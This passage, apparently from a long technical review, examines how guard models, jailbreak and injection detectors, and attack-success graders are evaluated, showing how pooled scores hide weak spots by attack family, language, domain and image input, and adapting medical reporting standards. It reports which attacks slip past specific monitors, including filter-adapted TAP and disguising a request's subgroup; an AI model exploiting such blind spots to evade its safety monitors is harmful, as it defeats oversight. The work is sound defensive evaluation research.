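Two studies of newer models found similar differences between kinds of traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the misuse probes now running on Gemini. They tested probes that detect cyberattack requests, using nine kinds of prompt. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on validation data that contained only two of the nine kinds: short everyday prompts and short attacks. The probe they selected gave these results.

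| Kind of prompt | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Harmless: short coding requests | 0.7% |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | 1.2% |
| Harmless: short security questions | 6.7% |
| Harmless: security conversations over several turns | 11.5% |
| Harmful: short attack requests | 91.4% |
| Harmful: attack requests in very long prompts | 97.0% |
| Harmful: attacks over several turns | 73.8% |
| Harmful: existing jailbreaks | 97.6% |
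| Harmful: automated red-teaming | 57.5% |

The developers accept some of this unevenness. In their error measure, a false alarm on everyday traffic counts 25 times as much as one on a security question. But the combined error can still hide a severe gap. A simpler attention probe had a weighted test error of 3.53%, slightly lower than the 3.71% of a small Gemini model instructed to classify prompts. Yet the probe missed 87.9% of the attacks in very long prompts, while the Gemini model missed 55.4%.

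In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) set thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. On new test data, the version built on Google's Gemma-3 flagged 6% of harmless text, and the version built on Microsoft's Phi-3.5 flagged 11% of harmless images. The Gemma-3 version had an F1 of 0.84 over the whole test set but missed all 140 injections from one source, all of which the Phi-3.5 version caught.

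### A separate threshold for each subgroup

One response is to calibrate on each subgroup's harmless prompts separately:

τ_k = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of harmless prompts in subgroup k

In the example with 900 everyday requests and 100 security questions, a 5% false-alarm limit for each group allows 45 false alarms on everyday requests and 5 on security questions. The total is still 50, but the threshold becomes stricter on attacks in everyday traffic and more lenient on attacks in security traffic.

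Length is a convenient property for this, because the system can measure it. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, study detectors of AI-written text that average a score over tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads. Averages over fewer tokens vary more. If the mean score of human text doesn't change with length, a threshold set for a false-positive rate of α at n₀ tokens gives a rate at n tokens of

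1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its (1 − α) quantile. For a 5% threshold set at 200 tokens, this predicts 36% at 10 tokens. The measured rate for a detector called Binoculars was 29.4%. For another detector, the mean score fell on short texts and the rate dropped to 1.0%. Separate thresholds for each length brought the average back to about 5% for every detector. Probes that average over tokens may have the same problem with length.

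Adjusting thresholds for one property of the text doesn't correct for the others. Janga and Zhan found that, even with thresholds matched to length, the same detector had false-positive rates at 50 tokens of 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news articles.

Different false-positive rates don't always justify different thresholds. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities in every subgroup, so that 30% of the prompts scoring 0.3 are harmful whichever subgroup they come from. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that the threshold with the lowest expected cost is then the same everywhere:

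t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

False-positive rates can still differ under this rule, because some subgroups contain more borderline prompts. A developer must choose between equalising those rates and minimising the total harm from errors. The argument for a single threshold also assumes that each type of error is equally harmful in every subgroup, and that scores stay accurate as attackers change what they send. It doesn't apply to the many jailbreak detectors whose scores aren't probabilities.

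*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) notes that group-specific thresholds give a designer more freedom but make the decision depend on knowing the group. A system can check whether an input contains an image, and Azov and colleagues use separate thresholds for text and images. It can also check a prompt's length, the number of turns and the product through which the prompt arrived, but it has no label for the attack family. Harmless prompts don't belong to attack families either, so designers can't use a false-positive budget to set a threshold for each family. The nearest substitute is a harmless group that resembles the attack, such as ordinary questions in Zulu.

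Some methods try to infer the group. *FairCal* (2021) calibrates face verification scores within clusters it finds in a model's features. On one dataset it was more accurate overall than methods that used the true group labels. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) looks for new attack methods in a stream of attack prompts. Its two detectors recognised 45.8% and 64.8% of unseen sources. With either one added, MTK and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 each escalated 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. But the windowed detector needs 12 prompts from a new source before earlier prompts stop affecting its decision, so it is little help against an attacker who sends one prompt from each of many accounts.

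Attackers can also disguise which group a request belongs to. If the threshold is 0.60 for everyday requests and 0.85 for security questions, an attack that scores 0.70 gets through whenever the system takes it for a security question. Lenient thresholds therefore give attackers a reason to imitate the groups that have them. A developer can avoid this by only lowering thresholds from the common value, so that no disguised attack faces a more lenient threshold than before. In the example, the everyday group would then produce 45 false alarms and the security group would still produce 30, which raises the overall false-positive rate from 5% to 7.5%. Alternatively, the developer can reserve lenient thresholds for groups that are hard to imitate, such as users the company has verified as security professionals.

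## What breakdowns of guard models and graders have found

Guard models released for general use vary in performance across types of attack at least as much as research detectors do. The guard models' results also vary by subject area, between text and images, and across kinds of harmless prompt.

### By type of attack

Fomin also ran several released classifiers on the collection used to test the probes. Llama Guard 3 classifies harmful content in conversations, and Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections. For comparison, Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B, a general chat model, to classify each prompt as malicious or not. The table gives the share of prompts each model flagged.

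| Type of prompt | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama-3.1-8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Injections in tool responses | – | – | 21.5% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| Datasets with several attack types | 54.5% | 38.8% | 73.8% |
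| Harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

The two Meta guards have no results for tool responses because they can't take descriptions of an agent's tools as input. Over the other five types, weighted by the number of malicious prompts in each, pooled recall is about 55% for Prompt Guard 2 and 29% for Llama Guard 3. Without password extraction, Prompt Guard 2's recall drops to about 43%. Llama Guard 3 has lower recall on four of the five types, but a service that mostly receives direct harmful requests would catch far more of them with Llama Guard 3 than with Prompt Guard 2.

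Two text classifiers built to detect prompt injection had opposite problems. ProtectAI's caught every password-extraction attempt and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but only 8% of indirect injections and none of the direct harmful requests. Deepset's caught at least 96% of every type but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. A breakdown of recall alone would have made Deepset's look better, even though it was the less usable detector.

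*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post from the AI safety organisation CeSIA, defends testing injection detectors on direct harmful requests because a misuse filter in real use has to handle a wide range of threats. CeSIA's benchmark, BELLS, separates how harmful a request is from whether it comes inside a jailbreak. It has 990 direct prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions from three attack families. In tests from early 2025, LLM Guard and the first Prompt Guard caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. LLM Guard did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none that used simple text encodings.

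The BELLS score gives 25% weight to recall on jailbreaks, 25% to recall on direct requests and 50% to avoiding false alarms on direct harmless prompts. A classifier that flagged nothing would get half the points. The score also leaves out harmless questions inside jailbreak templates, so flagging them doesn't lower a product's score. According to the post, some products flag every question in such a template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

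Wang and colleagues tested 13 guard configurations on nine attacks against Llama-3-8B. The next table gives recall for four guards that read the user's prompt, including the original version of Llama Guard.

| Attack | Prompts | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | 1,000 | 100% | 43.7% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| GCG (optimised) | 100 | 92% | 61% | 98% | 100% |
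| AutoDAN (optimised) | 100 | 58% | 52% | 98% | 99% |
| TAP (written by a model) | 100 | 6% | 54% | 94% | 93% |
| LLM-Fuzzer (written by a model) | 100 | 100% | 32% | 100% | 98% |
| DrAttack (disguised) | 100 | 6% | 16% | 50% | 64% |
| MultiJail (Bengali) | 315 | 0% | 4.8% | 20.3% | 65.1% |
| ActorAttack (several turns) | 600 | 0.5% | 3.3% | 24.3% | 26.0% |
| X-Teaming (several turns) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
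| Mean of the nine | | 40.3% | 29.6% | 64.8% | 72.0% |

Prompt Guard's mean recall of 40% hides large differences between attacks. It caught at least 92% of the prompts from each of three attacks, 58% from AutoDAN and no more than 6% from each of the other five. Pooling the prompts would raise its recall to 50%, because the 1,000 jailbreaks collected online would make up 40% of the total. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming generate new prompts for each guard, so small differences between guards on these attacks mean little.

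Wang and colleagues also rank the guards by a composite of attack success, missed attacks, delay, memory use and false alarms. Prompt Guard comes first because it is fast, needs almost no memory and raises few false alarms, which together outweigh its near-zero recall on three of the attacks. They acknowledge this gap and advise choosing a guard to suit the deployment.

A mean attack success rate can hide a failure in the same way. GuardReasoner had the lowest mean, with 13.5% of attacks getting past both the guard and the model. Eight of the attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time on average, but the X-Teaming attack succeeded 92% of the time.

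Comparing the study's missed-attack rates for guards that read prompts and guards that read answers also requires care. Llama Guard missed 70.4% of attacks when it read prompts and 22.5% when it read answers, but the second figure apparently counts the model's own refusals as catches. For guards that read answers, the share of missed attacks equals the attack success rate across all attacks. End-to-end attack success was almost the same whether Llama Guard read prompts (22.7%) or answers (22.5%), and only slightly higher with no guard (23.7%).

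### By subject area

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains. They extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents, such as platform rules, professional codes and laws. For each rule, language models then wrote examples that broke it and harmless counterparts on the same topic. The table gives F1 for five of the guards. The mean covers all 12 of the study's columns, which include subdivisions of some domains.

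| Guard | Mean of 12 | Messaging | EU privacy law | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 57.8 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 44.1 | 61.2 | 32.7 | 49.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.9 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 72.1 | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 76.5 | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |

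A developer who upgraded from Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4 would get better results on the three social-media columns and worse results on the other nine. The drop is largest on privacy law, where Llama Guard 4 caught only 3.4% of violations. Kang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off within model series, in which newer versions cover more kinds of risk but sometimes do worse on common ones.

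These F1 scores can still hide false alarms. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 64.6 on finance, with a recall of 82.8%. If the classes were balanced, these figures imply that it flagged nearly three-quarters of the harmless finance prompts.

Some low scores may reflect different policies rather than poor detection. A guard trained on a list of hazards such as violence and weapons is unlikely to flag breaches of data-protection rules. A bank or hospital that wants those rules enforced still needs to know that the guard won't flag breaches of them.

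Some splits revealed no large differences. The guards' relative performance was consistent within a domain. WildGuard, for example, scored between 74.3 and 76.0 on messaging, online communities and streaming. Kang and colleagues found that guards resisted adversarial attacks better when the risk was more severe, so the average may understate their robustness on the most severe risks.

### By language and modality

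The low recalls on Bengali prompts in Wang and colleagues' results suggest a language problem, but they could partly reflect the content of the requests, which the study didn't also test in English. Prompt Guard caught none of the Bengali prompts, while Gradient Cuff, which measures how small changes to the input affect the protected model's tendency to refuse, caught 85.1%, more than its mean of 73.1% over all nine attacks. The misses did little damage in this test because Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the Bengali prompts even without a guard.

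The results for images are clearer. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on images alone, requests about an image, and responses to those requests. It also averaged each guard's F1 over four text-only benchmarks.

| Guard | Text-only benchmarks | Image alone | Request about an image | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 74.4 | 25.9 | 61.1 | 74.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 79.7 | 27.2 | 84.5 | 85.8 |
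| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 80.6 | 63.9 | 86.1 | 73.5 |
| LLaVAShield-7B | 71.5 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 83.4 |
| Flagging everything | – | 66.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

The last row follows from the share of examples the benchmark counts as unsafe, which is 50% for images and 60% for requests and responses. Llama Guard 4 scores below that row in all three columns, despite its respectable average on text. Nemotron's scores on requests and responses don't show its weakness on images.

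The labels for requests and responses combine the verdicts of three guards, including Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL-7B. This should favour those two, so it can't explain Llama Guard 4's low score on requests. The labels are also uncertain near the boundary between safe and unsafe. When people placed 600 examples on the benchmark's five-level scale, they chose the same level as the label 52.5% of the time.

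*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that two text-only guards blocked most harmful requests in text but none in images, which they can't inspect. A guard built for both blocked nearly all of the requests in either form.

### By kind of harmless prompt

False alarms can be just as concentrated. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four sets of instructions for judging prompts and tested each on 10,054 prompts from three datasets of indirect injections and three sources of harmless text.

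| Instructions | Recall on indirect injections | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Question with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| "Security analyst" role | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The security-analyst wording has by far the highest recall, but its overall false-positive rate of 18.9%, which someone worried about injections might accept, hides much higher rates on some sources. With this wording, the judge flagged 40.6% of ordinary instructions from the OpenOrca dataset and 91.1% of harmless emails from BIPIA, which also supplied many of the injections. It apparently flags most emails whether or not they contain an attack, so an email assistant that used it would be unusable.

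In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the harmless prompts deliberately difficult. They collected 417 harmful requests in ten categories and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is paired with one about the history of bomb technology. They report the following results for prompts of this kind without any jailbreak.

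| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a judge | 99% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |

Topics involving physical harm accounted for 14.3% of the false alarms and disinformation for 5.9%, with the other eight categories in between. These are shares of all false alarms, not false-positive rates, so they depend partly on how many harmless prompts each category contains.

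Wang and colleagues found that Prompt Guard raised few false alarms and caught 6% of TAP and DrAttack prompts, but Xin and colleagues found that it flagged 94% to 100% of both. The results probably differ because the teams turned the model's output into decisions differently. The original Prompt Guard has separate labels for harmless text, injections and jailbreaks, so a team that counts both injections and jailbreaks as harmful will flag more prompts than one that counts only jailbreaks. Perfect recall across attack types does not show that a filter can detect attacks if it also flags every harmless prompt.

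### Results that were more even

Xin and colleagues' main conclusion is more favourable to safety classifiers. Nearly every jailbreak technique they tested could be detected by at least one of the six filters. They ran ten attacks, though not all of them on each of seven chat models, and checked both the prompts and the answers.

When used alone, most of the filters detected some attacks much better than others. On prompts aimed at GPT-4 Turbo, recall across attacks ranged from 0% to 97% for GradSafe, from 1% to 100% for the OpenAI moderation API, and from 39% to 100% for Llama Guard. For o3, it ranged from 93% to 100%. Across all the reported combinations of attack and chat model, at most 9% of cases got past both o3's check of the prompt and its check of the answer. This is good evidence that a capable general model can detect a wide range of known attacks. CeSIA also found that general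 models outperformed specialised products.

The favourable result therefore doesn't depend on Prompt Guard, whose inclusion would make "at least one filter" trivial. But blocking every prompt flagged by any of the other five filters would also block between 14% and 43% of the topic-matched harmless prompts, depending on how much the filters' false alarms overlap. Using o3 alone keeps the false-alarm rate at 14% and costs about one US cent per example. Everyday prompts are less alarming than these, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

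The attacks in the main test also weren't adapted to the filters. When Xin and colleagues adapted TAP to the OpenAI moderation filter, the attack's success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The adapted attack needed 3.4 rounds on average instead of 2.0. They didn't repeat this with o3, so its uniform results apply to attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

Combining guards can help when they make different mistakes. While calibrating the labels for *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues looked at items that three guards all judged safe. The source benchmarks labelled only 2.7% of those requests and 6.6% of those responses unsafe. These figures are also pooled, so they don't show whether the remaining misses fell in one harm category.

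### Graders and the missing class

A grader that misses harmful answers lowers every attack success rate based on its judgements. Suppose a fraction p of responses are truly harmful, and the grader flags a fraction s of those and a fraction f of the others. The measured attack success rate is then

s p + f (1 − p)

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) had eight graders label the same responses as refusals, evasive, compliant or gibberish. The responses came from two chat models, each given 900 prompts that combined 100 harmful requests with nine families of attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a majority vote over three attempts, served as the reference grader. These are the label counts for the responses from Gemma-3-12B.

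| Grader | Refusal | Evasive | Compliant | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 |

Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the responses but labelled none of them as successful attacks, while the reference labelled 128 that way. The agreement looks high because the reference labelled 71.6% of the responses as refusals, so a grader that labelled everything a refusal would have agreed with it that often.

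Measured attack success ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% on responses from the other chat model, Qwen2.5-7B. On the Gemma responses, the highest rate was about 22 times the lowest nonzero rate. The share of responses that weren't refusals varied only by less than a factor of two on both sets. The small graders usually marked harmful answers correctly as non-refusals, but labelled them evasive.

The graders also made more mistakes on some attack families than on others. Their instructions described evasive answers as ones that retreat into fiction, general education or disclaimers without giving harmful detail. Some attacks ask for harmful material in those same styles, and the small graders seem to have judged the style instead of the content. Across the two sets, the reference labelled 41 attacks with a fictional framing as successful. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B recognised none of them, while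 gpt-oss-20b recognised 37. Qwen3-8B recognised 21 of 30 successes in a more direct attack family, compared with 95 of 280 across all families.

This can distort comparisons between defences even when every defence faces the same prompts. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time against each of two defences, but every success against the first uses fictional framing and every success against the second uses a direct attack. A grader that detects none of the fictional successes and 80% of the direct ones would give attack success rates of 0% for the first defence and 16% for the second. Breaking the results down by attack family would not reveal the mistake, because the first defence would appear to block attacks that use fictional framing.

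Size alone doesn't explain which graders failed. The smaller gpt-oss model found slightly more successes than the larger one on both sets. The graders that did well were either large or generated reasoning before giving a label, but Bin Safi didn't test whether reasoning caused the difference. The study also didn't test small models trained as safety graders, or instructions without an "evasive" label, so its results don't rule out small graders in general.

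The reference grader may have missed some compliant responses. Human annotators labelled about 90 to 100 responses from each set, using a slightly different scheme. Weighted to match the full sets, their labels put compliance at 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the reference grader's labels on the same responses. The weighted samples are small, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size.

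Bin Safi proposes publishing how many times each grader used each label, a check that needs no human labels. If a grader labels 180 answers evasive and none compliant, that is a reason to read some of the evasive answers. When there are several graders, the check flags any grader whose count for a label is at most a third of the second-highest count among competent graders. A grader counts as competent if it agrees with the reference more often than a grader that always gives the reference's most common label. For compliant answers in the table, the second-highest count is 164, so the limit is about 55. The check therefore flags the three small graders but not Llama-3.3-70B, which has 67.

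The check applies only when some grader uses the label for at least 10% of responses. On a further 900 responses from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, no grader labelled more than 8.6% compliant, so the check did not apply, even though the three small graders detected only 2, 5 and 10 of the 41 successes found by the reference. A strong defence also leaves few successes, so the check is least likely to work when an evaluator most needs to know whether a low attack success rate is real. In that case, the evaluator can add known harmful responses from every attack family and count how many the grader detects.

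## What medicine learned about reporting test accuracy

Testing a grader on responses whose labels are already known is a small version of what medical researchers call a diagnostic accuracy study. In such a study, researchers give a test to a group of patients and compare its results with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. Most studies then report sensitivity and specificity. In *STARD 2015*, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) call it well established that these measures vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had, though readers can easily mistake them for fixed properties of the test.

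### The spectrum effect

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many tests had entered medical practice amid optimism and then proved worthless. They found two main causes. Some studies did not establish the diagnosis independently of the test result, and others included too narrow a range of patients. A test looks better than it is when the sick patients are very sick and the others are healthy. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

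Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how this happens in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are a matter of degree. A patient has diabetes if fasting blood glucose is above a cut-off, and every glucose measurement contains some error. That error rarely matters for someone far from the cut-off, but it can easily change the result for someone close to it. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many of the people tested are borderline cases. In one of their simulations, 20% of the population had the disease, and the test had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When they widened the gap between the sick and the healthy but kept the disease equally common, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

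They also describe a hypothetical family doctor who finds two studies of a test for bacterial infection. One compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending its orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The other tested the general population and reported 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's symptomatic patients have a bacterial infection, then 78% of those who test positive are infected by the first study's figures, compared with 50% by the second's.

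Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" to the older term "spectrum bias" because the variation in test accuracy between groups of patients is real. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivities for mild, moderate and severe disease, just as pooled recall is a weighted average over attack families. If a study includes only severe cases, its overall sensitivity is the sensitivity for severe disease alone.

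Changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts doesn't change a safety classifier's recall or false-positive rate, as long as the prompts within each class stay the same. In medicine, the patients within each class often differ between settings. Hospital clinics, for example, see more disease than family doctors do, and also more advanced disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, which found a significant association between disease prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about one in three of them.

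### How much study design inflates accuracy

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect of weak designs across 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity:

DOR = sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity) × specificity / (1 − specificity)

A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a DOR of 4 × 9 = 36. The relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR) divides the DOR in studies with a particular flaw by the DOR in studies of the same test without it. An RDOR above 1 means that studies with the flaw report higher accuracy.

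Studies that compared known patients with a separate group of healthy people had an RDOR of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For the test with a DOR of 36, tripling the DOR while specificity stays at 90% would raise apparent sensitivity from 80% to 92%. Lijmer and colleagues found smaller effects for other flaws. The RDOR was 1.3 when the people applying the reference standard knew the test result, and 1.4 when the study did not describe its patients. The last figure suggests that missing information about a test set is a reason to doubt a high score, though an omission can't inflate accuracy directly and probably accompanies other weaknesses.

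A later analysis, *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), covered 487 studies and found only one without a design flaw. Its RDOR for studies with severe cases and healthy controls was 4.9, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result alone doesn't establish that the design inflates accuracy. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that separate control groups and disease severity affect measured accuracy, with generally stronger effects on sensitivity than on specificity.

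The RDOR can also hide an effect, because it is a single number. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that a flaw which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity may leave the RDOR close to 1. This might explain why both analyses found no significant effect for some kinds of bias.

### Blatant attacks and bland chat

For safety classifiers, the counterpart to comparing severe cases with healthy controls is to take the harmful prompts from a collection of blunt requests, such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, such as Dolly. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out results, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and flagged 0.4% of Dolly, a DOR of about 2,500. It caught 42.8% of HarmBench and flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails, a DOR of about 3.6. These pairs were chosen to be far apart, and Fomin trained a separate probe for each dataset, so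 the ratio between the two DORs isn't comparable with Lijmer and colleagues' 3.0. The results do show that an evaluator could make the same method look nearly perfect or nearly useless by choosing the datasets.

Medical researchers address this problem by testing the people the test is intended for. They enrol everyone who arrives with suspicious symptoms, rather than collecting known patients and healthy volunteers separately, and give each person both the test and the reference standard. The controls are then people a doctor could plausibly have mistaken for patients. Harmless requests matched by topic to harmful ones, and harmless twins of prompt injections, serve a similar purpose in evaluating safety classifiers.

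The remedy works less well for harmful prompts, because attackers, unlike diseases, adapt to the test. A representative sample of last year's patients is a reasonable guide to next year's, but an attacker who learns that a filter catches role-play will try something else. Even a perfectly representative sample of past attacks shows only what people sent before the filter was in place, or what they sent to its predecessor. Sampling real traffic can give a good estimate of the false-positive rate, but measuring recall also requires tests by people who are trying to defeat the classifier.

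Advanced disease is usually easier to detect, so a doctor can often treat "severe" and "obvious" as the same thing. In prompts, the two don't always go together. A crude insult is obvious but does little damage, while a request for help with one step of making a pathogen may look like ordinary laboratory work. Evaluators therefore need to record a prompt's potential harm separately from how openly it asks.

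Enrolling every conversation also requires a lot of labeling when harmful ones are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, an evaluator must label about 100,000 to find 100 harmful ones. Medical screening studies have the same difficulty with rare diseases.

### What STARD asks authors to report

STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a checklist of what to report about a diagnostic accuracy study, not a guide to designing one. The first version appeared in 2003 with 25 items, and more than 200 biomedical journals adopted it. The 2015 version has 30 items. The checklist is meant to give readers enough information to judge how biased a study might be and whether its results apply to their own patients.

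Seven entries bear directly on pooled scores. The right-hand column translates each of them for safety classifiers.

| STARD 2015 item | What authors report | Equivalent for a safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 12a | The test's cut-off, the reason for it, and whether they chose it in advance | The threshold, the harmless prompts used to set it, and whether the evaluator fixed it before seeing the test results |
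| 17 | Any analyses of variability in accuracy, and whether they planned them in advance | Recall by attack family, harm category and language, and false-positive rate by kind of harmless prompt, with planned breakdowns marked |
| 20 | Who took part: demographic and clinical characteristics | What the test set contains: sources, dates, languages, lengths and number of turns |
| 21a | How severe the disease was in those who had it | How the harmful prompts divide by attack family, potential harm and openness |
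| 21b | What the people without the disease had instead | What the harmless prompts are: everyday chat, security questions, fiction, twins of attacks |
| 23 | Test results cross-tabulated against the reference standard | Counts of harmful and harmless prompts, flagged and not flagged, or the distribution of scores in each class |
| 24 | Estimates of accuracy with their precision, such as 95% confidence intervals | Recall and false-positive rate with confidence intervals |

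Items 21a and 21b directly address the spectrum effect. When a paper reports both, a reader can see, for example, that a guard model's 98% recall was measured on blunt requests, or that its 1% false-positive rate was measured on cooking questions. Item 21b is easier to overlook. A paper may list a dozen attack families but describe its negatives only as "benign prompts", which leaves half of the spectrum unreported.

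Item 12a matters because an evaluator who tries many thresholds on the test set and reports the best one will overstate accuracy. *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* (Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2015 revision, under which authors are asked to say which cut-offs and which item 17 analyses were planned and which were exploratory. The three most striking results from forty subgroups are worth checking, but results from three subgroups that were named beforehand and all reported are much stronger evidence.

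Readers can do the most with the cross tabulation in item 23. From its four counts they can calculate recall, precision, accuracy and F1, and work out what precision would be if harmful prompts were rarer. Item 23 specifies one table covering the whole study. If an evaluator publishes the same four counts for every subgroup, readers can also calculate a macro-average, standardise the results to their own mix of traffic, or combine them with those of other studies.

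Authors should also report how they handled indeterminate results (item 15) and missing data (item 16). For a safety classifier, these items would cover guard timeouts and grader refusals.

STARD does not require subgroup analysis. Item 17 covers "any analyses of variability", so authors need to report such analyses only if they carried them out. Usher-Smith and colleagues go further and say that authors should report how accuracy varies between readers, centres or subgroups of participants. A study that follows STARD but gives only one pooled sensitivity is still more informative than a bare score, because it also reports, under item 21a, each subgroup's share of the patients with the disease. A reader can combine that share with the pooled figure to calculate the masking bound.

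### STARD-AI and QUADAS-3

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025), published in September 2025, adapts STARD for artificial intelligence. It has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four are revised. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing detectors of AI-written text, paraphrases the full list. One new item covers analysing performance errors and assessing algorithmic bias and fairness. Others cover whether the data reflect the people the system is meant for, and how an external test set differs from the data used to build the system. Authors should also describe who labelled the data and how.

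The item on errors and bias goes beyond STARD 2015 because it raises the question of whom the errors affect, even when researchers had not planned to examine this. As paraphrased, however, it names no subgroups and sets no minimum number. An author could address it with a short comparison by age and sex and leave other variation unexamined.

*AUDIT-AI* also applies a medical checklist to a text classifier, and most items carry over easily. The protocol fixes three thresholds in advance (25%, 50% and 75%) and records that the commercial detectors' vendors don't disclose how they developed them. But it marks the severity item as not applicable and substitutes the distribution of topics. That would be a mistake for safety classifiers, because openness and potential harm are reasonable counterparts to clinical severity.

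STARD is for authors, while QUADAS helps reviewers decide how far to trust a published study. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published a new version, *QUADAS-3*, in February 2026, and the University of Bristol now recommends it for systematic reviews of test accuracy. Reviewers first state their question and describe the ideal trial for answering it. They then judge the risk of bias in four areas: participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. For the first three, they also judge whether the evidence applies to their question.

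The most relevant change for pooled scores is that reviewers now assess each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. The jailbreak detector MTK shows why this is useful. The first estimate of its recall on the SAA attack was doubtful because every prompt made the same request, but the estimates for the other attack families and for a later, more varied SAA set did not have this weakness. A reviewer limited to one verdict would have to either accept the doubtful estimate or reject the sound ones.

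Describing an ideal trial is also useful for safety classifiers, because it makes it easier to see where published evaluations depart from it. For an input filter on a public chatbot, the trial might measure false positives on a random sample of that chatbot's traffic and recall on fresh attacks from skilled red-teamers. The evaluators would fix the threshold beforehand, people who can't see the filter's scores would label the prompts, and every prompt would count in the results. Published evaluations don't have to match this ideal.

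### Subgroups that nobody labelled

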